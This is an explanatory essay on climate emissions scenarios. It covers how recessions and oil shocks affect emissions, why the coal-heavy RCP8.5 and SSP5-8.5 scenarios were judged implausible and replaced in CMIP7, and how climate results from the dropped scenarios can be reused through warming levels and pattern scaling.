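Burgess and colleagues tested the pandemic's effect on income forecasts by doubling the damage the IMF expected in April 2020. Even then, the growth rates that OECD countries and Asia would need to catch up with the baseline scenarios by 2040 largely overlapped with the range economists had projected. Even a large loss in one year raises the required growth rate only slightly when the recovery is spread over 20 years.

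### Oil shocks and slower growth

The 1973 oil crisis is a better example of a shock that changed the growth rate. Emissions had grown by 5.1% a year over the previous decade, but grew by only 1.6% a year from 1973 to 1989. By 1989 they were 42% below the level they would have reached at the earlier rate. Emissions fell by only 0.5% in 1974 and 0.1% in 1975, so a ranking by first-year effect would have put the oil crisis below all three shocks in the table.

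According to Peters and colleagues, the oil crises of 1973 and 1979 had lasting effects on emissions because prices stayed high long enough to change how countries produced and used energy. The world came to rely less on oil and more on natural gas. The crises can't explain all of the slowdown in emissions growth, since the rapid post-war economic growth of Europe and Japan would probably have ended anyway.

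A new oil shock, caused by the conflict in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, has cut oil use. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil CO2 emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with emissions from oil falling by 1.9% and those from coal rising by 0.6%. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The new total is above the 38.1 billion tonnes first published for 2025 only because the project has raised its estimates for past years by about 0.3 billion tonnes. Total CO2 emissions are still projected to reach a record, because El Niño has dried out South-East Asia and peat fires there have added to emissions from land use.

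Whether 2026 turns out like 2009 or like 1973 depends on whether people go back to oil when supplies recover. Glen Peters, who led the study of the financial crisis, says a one-year drop "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change". Some structural change is already happening. Carbon Brief reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. The International Energy Agency thinks emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that the crisis is speeding up electrification, according to the journalist Evans's (2026) summary of its latest outlook. The 2026 figure, a fall of 0.4%, can't settle the question because it is compatible with every row of the first table.

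### Do emissions fall as easily as they rise?

A forecaster who expects lower growth also needs to know how much it will affect emissions. According to CBS News' *Economic decline reduces carbon emissions slightly*, Richard York, a sociologist at the University of Oregon, analysed data from 1960 to 2008 and found that emissions fall in a shrinking economy at about half the rate they rise in a growing one. York's *Asymmetric effects of economic growth and decline on CO2 emissions* (2012) attributes the difference to the cars, energy-intensive homes, factories and transport networks that growth produces, which remain in use during a slump.

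Taken literally, this asymmetry would mean that recessions raise emissions in the long run. Suppose each 1% of growth adds 0.8% to emissions and each 1% of decline removes 0.4%. If GDP falls by 5% and then recovers fully, emissions fall by 2%, rise by 4.2% and end up about 2% higher than they started. Two countries with the same income at the start and end of a century would emit different amounts if one had had more recessions. It is hard to see why a recession would have that effect, so at least part of the asymmetry is probably due to timing.

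Burke, Shahiduzzaman and Stern (2015), in *Carbon dioxide emissions in the short run*, studied 189 countries from 1961 to 2010 and found no strong evidence that emissions respond differently in years of growth and years of decline. They did find a difference over longer periods. Growth raises emissions in the same year and in later years, especially from road transport, so emissions grow faster after booms and more slowly after recessions. York's explanation based on durable goods could also account for this delay, since people who buy a car in a boom drive it for years, and people who put off buying one in a recession save fuel for years. Measuring only the year of the recession would then understate how much CO2 it avoids.

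The pattern also varies between countries. Doda (2013), in *Emissions-GDP relationship in times of growth and decline*, sorts them into three groups: those where emissions follow GDP more closely during growth, those where they do so during decline, and those with no detectable difference. Jiang and Stern (2021) note that in the recessions of 1981–82, 2001 and 2008–09, emissions fell about as much as expected from the drop in GDP.

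World totals don't fit York's ratio well either. Peters and colleagues counted only one year between 1970 and 2010 in which global GDP fell, but ten in which CO2 emissions fell. They suggest that countries in a crisis keep up output by supporting activities that use less energy. Emissions also fell more than GDP during the pandemic. The size of the drop also depends on which activity stops. Burke and colleagues found that emissions respond most to industrial output, less to services and least to agriculture, and that external shocks have a relatively large effect.

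These short-run responses are not a reliable guide to how slower growth would affect emissions over a century. In *Trends and Cycles in CO2 Emissions and Incomes*, Cohen, Jalles and colleagues (2022) separated long-run trends from the business cycle in data for 1960 to 2018. They found that the emissions trend had begun to decouple from the GDP trend in richer countries, particularly in Europe, but not yet in developing countries. If a forecast is permanently wrong about European growth, the resulting error in emissions may therefore be smaller than a recession there would suggest.

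### When leaving out recessions biases a forecast

The SSPs give income per person only at intervals of five to ten years, so a two-year recession can fall between two data points and not show up. Nobody can predict the date of a recession in the 2060s, and adding one at an arbitrary date would not improve a forecast for 2100. A smooth path is harmless if its growth rate is an average of good and bad years.

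An economy that grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 2% in the tenth has average growth of 2.5%. A modeller who projects the average from the whole record will miss every recession but still get income in 2100 about right. If the modeller instead treats 3% as the normal rate and recessions as accidents, projected growth will be half a point too high on average, and projected income will be about 45% too high after 75 years. But if a year of 8% growth follows each recession and makes up the lost ground, growth over the decade averages 3%, and 3% is the right rate to project.

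The bias therefore depends on whether economies recover the output they lose. A permanent loss of 5% once a decade has the same long-run effect as growth half a percentage point a year slower, which made a difference of 0.2 °C in the first table. If York is right and emissions respond only half as strongly to lost output, the difference is about 0.1 °C.

Burgess and colleagues warn that there will be more global recessions before 2100 and that scenarios will overestimate growth unless they allow for them. One cause they mention is the assumption that after every recession GDP returns to its potential, which is what an economy could produce at normal capacity. This assumption enters the SSPs' early years through the IMF and OECD forecasts. The bias carries over to later decades if modellers use periods without crises to estimate how fast poor countries catch up.

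The problem is likely to be worst in regions where crises are common, and leaving out 2008 and 2009 did little to reduce the growth error in those regions. People in much of Africa still emit little CO2, so for now overestimating growth there distorts the income forecast far more than the temperature forecast. The temperature error would grow if these countries industrialised with fossil fuels.

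## Cheap renewables, coal and the end of the highest emissions scenario

RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 were the highest emissions scenarios in the IPCC's fifth and sixth assessments. In both, people burn several times as much coal in 2100 as they do today. Solar power, wind power and batteries have since become cheap, and in April 2026 the designers of the CMIP7 scenarios judged such high emissions implausible. Of the four Kaya factors, carbon intensity went most clearly wrong.

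RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 reached the same forcing from almost opposite assumptions about society. RCP8.5, published in 2011, combined a large population with slow income growth and modest gains in energy efficiency. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that SSP5-8.5 has a small population that becomes very rich. In SSP5, each person uses about 250 gigajoules of energy a year by 2100, 3.3 times as much as when Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) made the comparison in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?* A mistake about population or income therefore can't explain why both scenarios lost credibility, but both relied on coal.

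Researchers chose RCP8.5 because it was at about the 90th percentile of the published baseline scenarios. Nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so this did not mean that the world had a 10% chance of exceeding it. The modellers who built RCP8.5 added to the confusion by describing it as a "relatively conservative business as usual case", a phrase that appears in *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020). Many researchers then treated it as the likely result of doing nothing about climate change. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on the RCPs and the CMIP7 design, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather that it was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk scenario (*Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario*, 2026).

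### Why the models returned to coal

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi examined 200 baseline scenarios from the fifth assessment, generated by 14 integrated assessment models. The table shows coal production in these scenarios, in exajoules (EJ). For comparison, the world used about 560 EJ of energy from all sources in 2016.

| | Coal production (EJ a year) |
|---|---|
| Actual, 2016 | 150 |
| Lowest baseline, 2100 | 200 |
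| 20th percentile, 2100 | 360 |
| Median, 2100 | 500 |
| 80th percentile, 2100 | 760 |
| Highest baseline, 2100 | 1,760 |

Even in the baseline with the least coal, coal production was a third higher in 2100 than in 2016. Total energy use also grew, but more slowly, so coal's share would rise from about 27% to roughly 40% in a typical baseline. RCP8.5 was near the top of the range. By most accounts its coal use increases about fivefold, though Roger Pielke Jr. says eightfold, perhaps because he counts from an earlier year.

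The modellers based their view of fossil fuel supplies on a 1997 study by Hans-Holger Rogner. Rogner started with all the oil, gas and coal in the ground, including deposits too poor or too deep to be worth extracting. Companies learn to extract fuel more cheaply as they gain experience, and Rogner assumed that these gains would compound every year, eventually making even the low-grade deposits affordable to extract. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi call this theory "learning-by-extracting" and note that nobody had checked it against data. They found that models using it default to coal where information about other fuels runs out. In RCP8.5, industry turns coal into liquid fuel for vehicles as oil becomes scarce.

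The reserve-to-production ratio is the number of years that known, affordable deposits would last at the current rate of production. Twenty years before *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question* (Ritchie and Dowlatabadi, 2016), this ratio was 300 years or more for coal, so modellers treated coal as a virtually unlimited backup.

But the ratio overstates how long coal will last if production grows. If production rises fivefold over 90 years at a steady rate, people use as much coal in that time as they would in about 225 years at the starting rate, which is three quarters of a 300-year reserve. Estimates of recoverable coal have since fallen, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that in baseline scenarios, people commonly burn many times the current estimate by 2100.

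The learning theory has not done well in tests either. *Evaluating the Learning-by-Doing Theory of Long-Run Oil, Gas, and Coal Economics* compared the theory with industry cost data. Oil and gas companies' operating costs showed signs of learning, but their capital spending did not, and coal reserves had not developed as the theory predicted.

A scenario can include burning more fossil fuel than today's reserves hold and still be possible, because reserves grow when prices rise or technology improves. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that even their new High scenario uses considerably more fossil fuel than the world's estimated reserves. Its use stays well below estimated resources, which include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to extract now. The old scenarios required coal to be abundant and to stay cheaper than its competitors for most of a century.

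RCP8.5's assumption that coal use would quintuple by 2100 looked less strange in 2011 than it does today. According to McSweeney and colleagues, world coal use had grown by nearly 50% in the previous decade, or about 4% a year. Quintupling it by 2100 would take growth of less than 2% a year. The assumption was therefore quite modest compared with recent growth, though hard to believe when compared with coal reserves.

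### The cost of solar power and batteries

Coal use could keep growing in RCP8.5 only if competing energy sources stopped getting cheaper. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that in this scenario the investment cost of coal keeps falling while solar, wind and nuclear power make no further progress. Pielke quotes this finding in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* and adds that all four RCPs required solar panel costs to fall more slowly after 2011 than before.

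Integrated assessment models greatly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), by Rupert Way and others, collected 2,905 of these models' projections for the yearly fall in solar costs between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6%, and none was above 6%. The actual rate was 15%. Over the decade, costs fell by 80%, compared with 23% under the average projection. Batteries, which power electric cars and store solar power for the evening, had also been getting cheaper by around 10% a year.

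The error in solar costs was 12 percentage points a year, compared with one to three points for regional income growth. It had little effect on world emissions at first, because solar power supplied very little energy in 2010 and cheaper panels don't shut existing coal plants. The effect grows once solar power becomes the cheaper choice for new plants. By then the error may also have grown, because in a model where costs fall with cumulative production, expensive solar power is rarely built and so stays expensive.

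Jesse Ausubel, who studies long-run trends in technology, objected to this kind of assumption long before RCP8.5. In a 1990 review of the first IPCC report, he criticised its "business as usual" scenario for assuming that the decline in the world's carbon intensity would stop and then reverse. Carbon intensity had been falling for more than a century as people moved from wood and coal to oil and gas. Ausubel made the same objection in a 1995 article, which Pielke (2026), in *Is the New HIGH Climate Scenario Plausible?*, describes as perhaps the first paper to identify the flaw that later discredited RCP8.5.

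Coal use has not fallen yet. Pielke's figures imply about 165 EJ in 2025, compared with the 150 EJ that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi give for 2016. But coal's share of world energy has been shrinking since about 2013. The International Energy Agency also sharply cut its projections of coal power in its outlooks for 2020 to 2022, according to the American think tank AEI. The case against a fivefold increase therefore depends mostly on future energy costs and only partly on coal use so far.

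### The dispute of 2020

In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought scenarios like RCP8.5 were becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy published an opposing view that year, summarised in Woodwell Climate Research Center's *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. They found that total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that the scenario was also the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies. They recommended using it to assess risks up to 2050.

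The 1% match is weak evidence about later decades because 15-year totals differ so little between scenarios. Reaching the SSP5-8.5 total would still require average emissions of 99 billion tonnes of CO2 a year from 2024 to 2100, about two and a half times the present rate.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. Choosing the wrong scenario matters less for a planner looking at 2050 than for one looking at 2100. Suppose annual emissions rise steadily from 40 to 80 billion tonnes between 2020 and 2050 in one scenario and stay at 40 in another. Cumulative emissions would differ by 600 billion tonnes by 2050, and warming by 0.27 °C, which is less than the uncertainty about the climate's response. If emissions in the first scenario kept rising at that pace until 2100, the difference in warming would be almost 2 °C.

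The IPCC moved closer to Hausfather and Peters' position in its 2021 report. *Impacts and risks of "realistic" global warming projections for the 21st century* (2024) quotes the IPCC's judgment that recent changes in the energy sector had made emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 unlikely. The IPCC also cited an International Energy Agency scenario based on stated policies. In such studies, fossil and industrial emissions stayed roughly constant until 2070, close to the middle scenarios. SSP5-8.5 was still the top of the temperature range in the IPCC report.

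### What the scenario designers decided

The CMIP7 designers wanted every scenario to be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood of occurring. Van Vuuren and colleagues concluded that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 are no longer plausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent emissions. *New global emission scenarios*, from van Vuuren's own Utrecht University, explains that emissions have mostly followed a middle path in recent years, which lowers the starting point for any new projection. Renewables grew much faster than expected as their costs fell, and governments have adopted some climate policies, though these are still limited.

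Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgment. They published no formal test of the limits of plausible emissions, which is one of Pielke's complaints. The scenarios also leave out climate damage. This matters most for the High scenario, because warming of more than 3 °C might slow economic growth and so reduce emissions.

The High scenario was meant to be "as high as plausible". In it, governments roll back climate policy, countries cooperate less, and interest in fossil fuels revives. The cost of renewable energy also falls more slowly, perhaps because the minerals for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries become scarce in some regions. The scenario still includes a pessimistic assumption about clean technology, but it no longer depends on coal dominating the world's energy supply. Coal production reaches 247 EJ in 2100, which would put it in the bottom fifth of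 the older baselines in the table.

After the decision to retire RCP8.5, US president Donald Trump wrote in May 2026 that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. As McSweeney and colleagues point out, the IPCC neither designed nor retired RCP8.5. Integrated assessment modellers developed it as a scenario rather than a forecast, and the researchers who design scenarios for CMIP retired it.

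### Old and new scenarios in the same climate model

Published warming figures for different generations of scenarios are hard to compare. The sixth assessment estimated 4.4 °C of warming under SSP5-8.5, but that figure is an average for 2081–2100 and is based on different climate evidence than the 2026 estimates. Hausfather ran the old and new emissions through the same 841 versions of the FaIR emulator, so any difference in the results comes from the emissions.

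The table compares these results with the TCRE rule of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. The last two columns show how much less warming there is in each scenario than in SSP5-8.5.

| Scenario | Total CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | Reduction in FaIR | Reduction by TCRE rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 | 7,600 | 4.7 °C | – | – |
| SSP3-7.0 | 5,140 | 3.7 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.1 °C |
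| CMIP7 High | 3,820 | 3.3 °C | 1.4 °C | 1.7 °C |
| CMIP7 Medium | 2,814 | 2.9 °C | 1.8 °C | 2.2 °C |

Replacing SSP5-8.5 with the High scenario halves future CO2 emissions but lowers total warming by only 30%, partly because the total includes warming that has already happened. By the TCRE rule, cutting emissions by 3,780 billion tonnes should reduce warming by 1.7 °C, 0.3 °C more than the emulator gives.

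Part of the gap probably comes from the emulator. For 2081–2100, Hausfather's runs of SSP5-8.5 give 4.2 °C, compared with 4.4 °C in the sixth assessment. If these runs are also about 0.2 °C too cool in 2100, and those for the High scenario are about right, the true reduction would be 1.6 °C.

Gases other than CO2, which the rule leaves out, could account for the rest. In the same emulator, RCP8.5 warms by 4.9 °C, about 0.3 °C more than SSP5-8.5 despite lower CO2 emissions, because it has much more methane and nitrous oxide. (Hausfather gives 4.6 °C for SSP5-8.5 in that comparison and 4.7 °C in the other.) A gap of 0.3 °C is also well within the rule's uncertainty. The emulator's reduction works out at 0.37 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, within the IPCC's likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

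Hausfather also ran A1FI, the highest scenario from the SRES set of 2000, which reached 4.6 °C. The top of the range therefore stayed between 4.6 and 4.9 °C for three generations of scenarios, even though the population and income assumptions changed completely from RCP8.5 to SSP5-8.5. It fell by more than a degree only when modellers changed their assumptions about energy. The population and income figures were updated in the same round, but in SSP3, the High scenario's storyline, projected income per person in 2100 barely changed and projected population rose.

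### How much of the drop is real progress?

Under SSP5-8.5, the scenario people once associated with having no climate policy, warming is about 1.7 °C higher than Hausfather expects under current policy. Several researchers disagree about how much of this difference is due to action on climate change. Their disagreement is entirely about emissions, so in principle they could settle it without learning anything more about how the climate works.

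Andrew King, a climate scientist who helped design the new scenarios, takes the most favourable view in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King, 2026), whose subtitle attributes the change to action "making a difference". Chris Smith, who also helped design them, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions.

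Pielke thinks that RCP8.5 was implausible from the day it appeared because of its coal assumptions. In his view, a scenario is plausible only if it agrees with the theory and evidence available when it is written, so later events can't make it implausible. He compares RCP8.5's defenders to a father who sees his son grow a foot in four years, calculates that the boy will be nine feet tall at 28, and then credits a good diet when he stops at six foot two. He also thinks modellers in 2011 should have expected the fall in solar costs, which he regards as the continuation of a fifty-year trend. He says climate researchers should have corrected course by 2017, when Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their paper on coal.

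Hausfather, Peters and Forster take a position between these two in *On the death of RCP8.5*. They agree that RCP8.5 was never likely, even without climate policy, so it is a poor starting point for measuring progress. They start instead from the average of the baseline scenarios in the sixth assessment's database, which gives about 3.5 °C of warming in 2100. An early version of the Medium scenario gave 2.8 °C, so they estimate that policy and technology have lowered projected warming by 0.7 °C. The remaining 1.0 °C of the drop from RCP8.5 comes from correcting an exaggerated starting point. With the final Medium figure of 2.9 °C, the estimate for policy and technology is 0.6 °C.

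They acknowledge that this is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the progress. They suspect that 3.5 °C is a little low, since the database dates from 2022 and some of its scenarios already include cheaper clean energy. As a check, they cite warming estimates of 3.5 °C from the International Energy Agency and 3.6 °C from the research group Climate Action Tracker, both made before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker's estimate has since fallen to 2.6 °C.

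Pielke's criticism applies to the 3.5 °C as well. If nearly all baselines assumed a return to coal, their average is too high, and some of the 0.7 °C is also a correction of bad assumptions. The coal figures from the fifth assessment support him, since none of the 200 baselines put coal production in 2100 below its 2016 level. The two outside estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because energy agencies were also projecting more coal in those years. However, the fall in solar costs depended partly on governments. Hausfather and colleagues point to American research funding in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan in the 1990s and 2000s, and enormous investment by China since then. If government policy helped produce the fifty-year trend in solar costs, extrapolating that trend includes the effect of policy.

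The estimate of 0.7 °C is therefore best understood as the change in what energy modellers expect, which is at least partly progress. It can't be divided into the effects of policy, technology that would have come anyway, and better knowledge of coal. The cause still matters to forecasters, because they could have caught an assumption that was already unreasonable in 2011 by comparing it with coal reserves and past solar costs, but only a wide range of scenarios could have covered one that later events made wrong.

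Pielke also has doubts about the new High scenario. In May, before the full data came out, he suspected that it still relied on the return to coal. He now accepts its coal use as extreme but plausible, but still objects to its carbon intensity after 2050. By his figures, the world emitted 0.795 tonnes of carbon per kilowatt-year of energy in 1900 and 0.516 in 2024. If the long-run decline of 0.4% a year continues, carbon intensity will fall to 0.370 in 2100. In the High scenario, it follows that trend until mid-century, then stops improving and ends at 0.471.

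Even if he is right, his objection would change the forecast only slightly. If High followed the trend, its emissions in 2100 would be about 21% lower. If that gap builds up evenly from 2050 and energy use stays the same, total emissions fall by around 280 billion tonnes and warming by just over 0.1 °C. By his own figures, carbon intensity has fallen by only about 0.2% a year since 1990, half the long-run rate. At that pace it would reach 0.440 in 2100, not far below the High scenario. Carbon intensity might fall slightly more slowly than that in a world that abandons climate policy, but a complete halt in the decline after 2050 still needs an explanation.

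### Could the world still warm by more than 4 °C?

Temperatures could approach those projected under SSP5-8.5 even if emissions stay well below that scenario's, because the climate could be more sensitive than the best estimate. In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (2026), climate scientist Andrew Dessler argues that such temperatures are plausible and that the US government should therefore not remove the scenario from a national climate report, as it has proposed. He ran the FaIR climate emulator with emissions from SSP5-8.5 and the middle scenario, SSP2-4.5, and found that 0.5% of the SSP2-4.5 runs warmed more than the median SSP5-8.5 run.

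This is a claim about the climate's response, so neither cheap solar power nor a mistake about coal can refute it. It does depend on the most extreme 0.5% of the emulator's 841 runs, or about four runs. Whether a one-in-200 chance counts as plausible depends on the definition, and planners of dams and nuclear plants do consider risks that small. Researchers could also study this risk directly by looking at the most sensitive models under middling emissions. Dessler agrees, but says that there are few such studies, while the literature on RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 is large.

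Less extreme outcomes are considerably more likely. Hausfather gives the Medium scenario about a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100, and 4 °C is within the 5–95% range for the High scenario. Besides a more sensitive climate, Utrecht University mentions that land and oceans might absorb less CO2 than expected.

The odds of exceeding 4 °C rise further if emissions continue after 2100. *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk* (Hausfather, 2026) puts the chance of exceeding it by 2150 at about 30% under the Medium scenario and about 70% under High. Hausfather's earlier analysis, which counted a threshold as crossed only when the 20-year average temperature passed it, gave about 25% and 60%.

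Pielke objected to the emissions behind these figures in *Fool Us Once* (Pielke, 2026), calling the figures a way to bring RCP8.5 back. Integrated assessment models produced the CMIP7 scenarios only up to 2100. The designers then extended each path by simple rules, without modelling the economy or energy system, so that climate scientists could study slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets. Total CO2 emissions in the High scenario by 2150 are about the same as in RCP8.5 by 2100. Pielke argues that nobody should attach odds to such a path or present it as the result of current policies.

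Hausfather's percentages are sound as odds conditional on an emissions scenario, because they reflect only uncertainty about the climate. But he describes the Medium odds as those on "the path we are on today", which makes them closer to an unconditional forecast, and Pielke is right to object. Medium's extension adds about 1,300 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2100 and 2150, or roughly 0.6 °C of warming by the TCRE rule. No projection of population, income or energy technology supports those added emissions.

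## Reusing climate results after their scenario has been dropped

Researchers ran thousands of studies on RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 before the scenario designers judged such high emissions implausible, largely because clean energy had become cheap. The climate results are conditional on those emissions, so they can still be right even if people never burn that much coal. But the dates are unreliable, because warming projected for the 2060s may not arrive until the 2090s, if at all.

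Redoing the climate runs and impact studies with new scenarios would take years. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that in the previous round, the first emissions data came in 2015 and the final climate runs in 2020, with impact studies starting even later. They expect researchers to have little time for impact studies with the new scenarios before the next IPCC report, so that report will probably have to rely on many results from the old scenarios.

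### Sorting results by warming instead of by year

A climate result depends much less on its scenario if researchers report it for a global warming level, such as 2 or 3 °C above 1850–1900, instead of a particular year. The IPCC treats a model run as reaching 2 °C in the middle year of the first 20-year period whose average warming is 2 °C. Researchers can then look at heatwaves or rainfall around that year and combine runs from several scenarios. The IPCC (2021) presented its projections of extreme weather this way, for levels from 1.5 to 4 °C, and included the information needed to convert them back to scenarios.

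A finding from a dropped scenario can be re-dated by working out when a lower scenario reaches the same warming. Suppose a model run under RCP8.5 passes 3 °C in 2065, and a study finds that a region then has dangerous heat every summer. Hausfather's median for the High scenario is 3.3 °C in 2100. If the world is warming late in the century at the present human-caused rate of 0.27 °C per decade, it passes 3 °C around 2090. The Medium scenario is at 2.9 °C in 2100 and passes 3 °C shortly before 2110 if emissions follow its extension beyond 2100. Under High, dangerous heat every summer would therefore begin about 25 years later than the study found. Under Medium it would begin more than 40 years later, and under the lowest scenarios it would probably never begin.

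Results for the end of the century are delayed even more. In *New Global Climate Scenarios*, the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL expects the High scenario to reach the old highest scenario's 2100 temperature around 2150. Studies of a world above 4 °C could still describe this century if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate. Partly for this reason, PBL sees no need to replace the climate scenarios that Dutch planners now use.

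Sorting results by warming level also deals with one kind of error in the physics. Many CMIP6 models warm faster than other evidence suggests, so they would reach each level too early even with the right emissions. Their results for 3 °C may still be usable, because a model can overestimate how fast the world warms and still be right about what a given amount of warming does to a region. *RIME-X v1.0* (Schwind, Perrette and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool based on this idea. The tool takes the range of regional outcomes at each warming level from large climate and impact models. It combines this with the odds of reaching each level, taken from a simple climate model that can run any emissions path, to give a range of regional outcomes for each year. The method suits outcomes that depend mainly on the warming level, and that condition needs testing.

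*Regional climate projections using global warming levels* (2020) finds that over most land, models agree better at a given warming level than at a given date late in the century. Earlier in the century, they agree better at a given date. Models still disagree a good deal about extreme heat at the same warming level. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 11* notes that regional projections of temperature extremes differ more because of local processes, such as soils drying out, than because of differences in global warming.

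Users of old studies also have to check what "1.5 °C" meant at the time. The IPCC has raised its estimate of past warming since its 2018 special report, so the impacts that report listed for 1.5 °C now correspond to 1.57 °C.

### Scaling a regional pattern

If no model run passes through the temperature of interest, researchers can use pattern scaling:

local warming = local coefficient × global warming

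A place with a coefficient of 1.5 warms by 4.5 °C when the world warms by 3 °C. The coefficients have to come from climate models. Runs with strong warming are good for estimating them because natural variability hides less of the signal. *Building Interpretable Climate Emulators for Economics* (2024), for example, uses coefficients that earlier researchers fitted to RCP8.5 runs from 41 models.

In *Understanding pattern scaling errors across a range of emissions pathways*, Wells, Jackson and colleagues (2023) tested how well a pattern from one scenario works for another, using eight Earth system models and five SSP scenarios, from SSP1-1.9 to SSP5-8.5. For each model and all 25 pairs of scenarios, they calculated the coefficients from the first scenario, multiplied them by the global warming in the second, and compared the result with the model's own run of the second scenario.

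Using a pattern from a higher scenario for a lower one gave an average local error of about 0.1 °C. Going from a lower scenario to a higher one gave an error of about 0.2 °C for small steps and almost 0.5 °C for the largest, from SSP1-1.9 to SSP5-8.5. The error is larger in this direction because the pattern is multiplied by more warming, which enlarges any flaw in it. When the highest scenario is dropped, nearly all reuse is for lower scenarios, so reusing RCP8.5 results mostly means going in the direction with smaller errors.

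These averages cover the whole century, and errors are larger in some places and decades. When Wells and colleagues used the SSP5-8.5 pattern for SSP1-1.9, local errors in 2070–2100 generally stayed below 0.5 °C. An error of that size is small compared with the 4.4 °C of global warming in SSP5-8.5 but large compared with the 1.4 °C in SSP1-1.9.

Other results can be scaled from daily data. *DiffESM* (2024) describes a machine-learning emulator trained on daily temperature and rainfall from RCP8.5 runs alone. It reproduced the daily statistics of RCP2.6 and RCP4.5 about as well as those of RCP8.5. However, the emulator was given maps of average temperature or rainfall as input, so this tested whether daily weather can be predicted from those averages. It did not test whether the averages can be predicted from global warming. The RCPs are also an easy test because all four assume similar cuts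 in air pollution.

### Why the pattern holds, and where it changes

It may seem surprising that one map works for such different futures. Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, explain it by applying the energy balance equation to each place separately. In the simplest case, where forcing grows exponentially and changes in the heat that winds and currents carry between places are negligible, the solution is:

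local warming = P × F ÷ (λ + g × C)

F is the global forcing and g is its growth rate. P is the place's forcing relative to the global average, λ is the extra heat it loses to space per degree of warming, and C is its heat capacity. F is the same everywhere, so dividing local warming by global warming cancels it and leaves a pattern that stays fixed as long as g, P, λ and C don't change.

Each of those terms can change. The growth rate g affects land and ocean differently because the ocean's C is large. While forcing grows quickly, the ocean warms much less than land. If forcing levels off, the ocean gradually makes up the delayed warming. A 3 °C world that is still warming therefore has hotter land and cooler oceans than one that has been stable at 3 °C for centuries. In the re-dated example, if RCP8.5 reaches Hausfather's 4.9 °C in 2100, it warms by over 0.5 °C per decade after passing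 3 °C. That is about twice the rate in the High scenario, so the study of dangerous summers may slightly overstate the heat on land.

The evidence suggests that the choice of scenario has only a modest effect this century on the ratio of local to global warming. Giani and colleagues compared SSP1-1.9 with SSP5-8.5 and found nearly the same ratio for land as a whole, for the tropical oceans and for most of the Southern Ocean. Wells and colleagues found more warming over land relative to global warming in SSP5-8.5, but the coefficients relating local to global warming differed by less than 0.3 in most places, and the models often disagreed about where the differences occurred.

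In the Arctic, λ changes as the ice melts. Bright ice reflects sunlight, so losing it amplifies warming, but this effect ends once the ice is gone. Giani and colleagues found that the area near the pole warms three to four times as much as the global average, depending on the scenario and the year. At 3 °C of global warming, that means 9 to 12 °C of warming near the pole.

Scenarios in which warming peaks and then declines are also difficult for pattern scaling, because it makes every place peak in the same year as the global average. In climate models, tropical land and oceans tend to peak earlier, and the Arctic and Southern Ocean later. Van Vuuren and colleagues list these scenarios among the open problems for emulators, since there are few full model runs to train them on, and ask modelling groups to run all seven new scenarios in full.

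### Air pollution and rainfall

P changes when air pollution moves or declines. CO2 spreads through the whole atmosphere, but aerosols mostly stay near where people emit them. Wells and colleagues compared historical runs with only greenhouse gases to runs with only aerosols. Per degree of global temperature change, aerosols changed local temperatures more than greenhouse gases did, by over half a degree in the northern mid-latitudes and by a full degree in the most polluted parts of Asia. These are extreme cases, because real scenarios contain both.

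The IPCC has high confidence that aerosols affect regional heat and rainfall extremes. Its chapter on extremes cites model evidence that cleaner air caused a substantial part of the warming of Western Europe's hottest days since the mid-1990s. Two worlds that both warm by 3 °C could therefore have different heatwaves if their aerosol levels differ. This matters for reusing RCP8.5 results, because RCP8.5 assumed falling aerosol emissions, while pollution controls in the High scenario depend on how its society develops. Van Vuuren and colleagues are less worried, since climate models don't yet agree on how regional differences in pollution change the climate. But that disagreement is a reason to widen the range of error and doesn't show that the effect is small.

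Another reason rainfall is harder to re-date than temperature is that the same warming can come with different rainfall, depending on how fast CO2 rose. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024) points out that a rapid rise in CO2 at first reduces average global rainfall, which recovers only after temperatures have risen.

The heaviest downpours are more predictable than average rainfall because warmer air holds more water vapour. According to the IPCC, the extra vapour alone makes these downpours 4–8% heavier per degree of warming. Changes in winds and storms can outweigh this effect locally, and they counteract it in large parts of the subtropics.

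### Errors in the new temperature path

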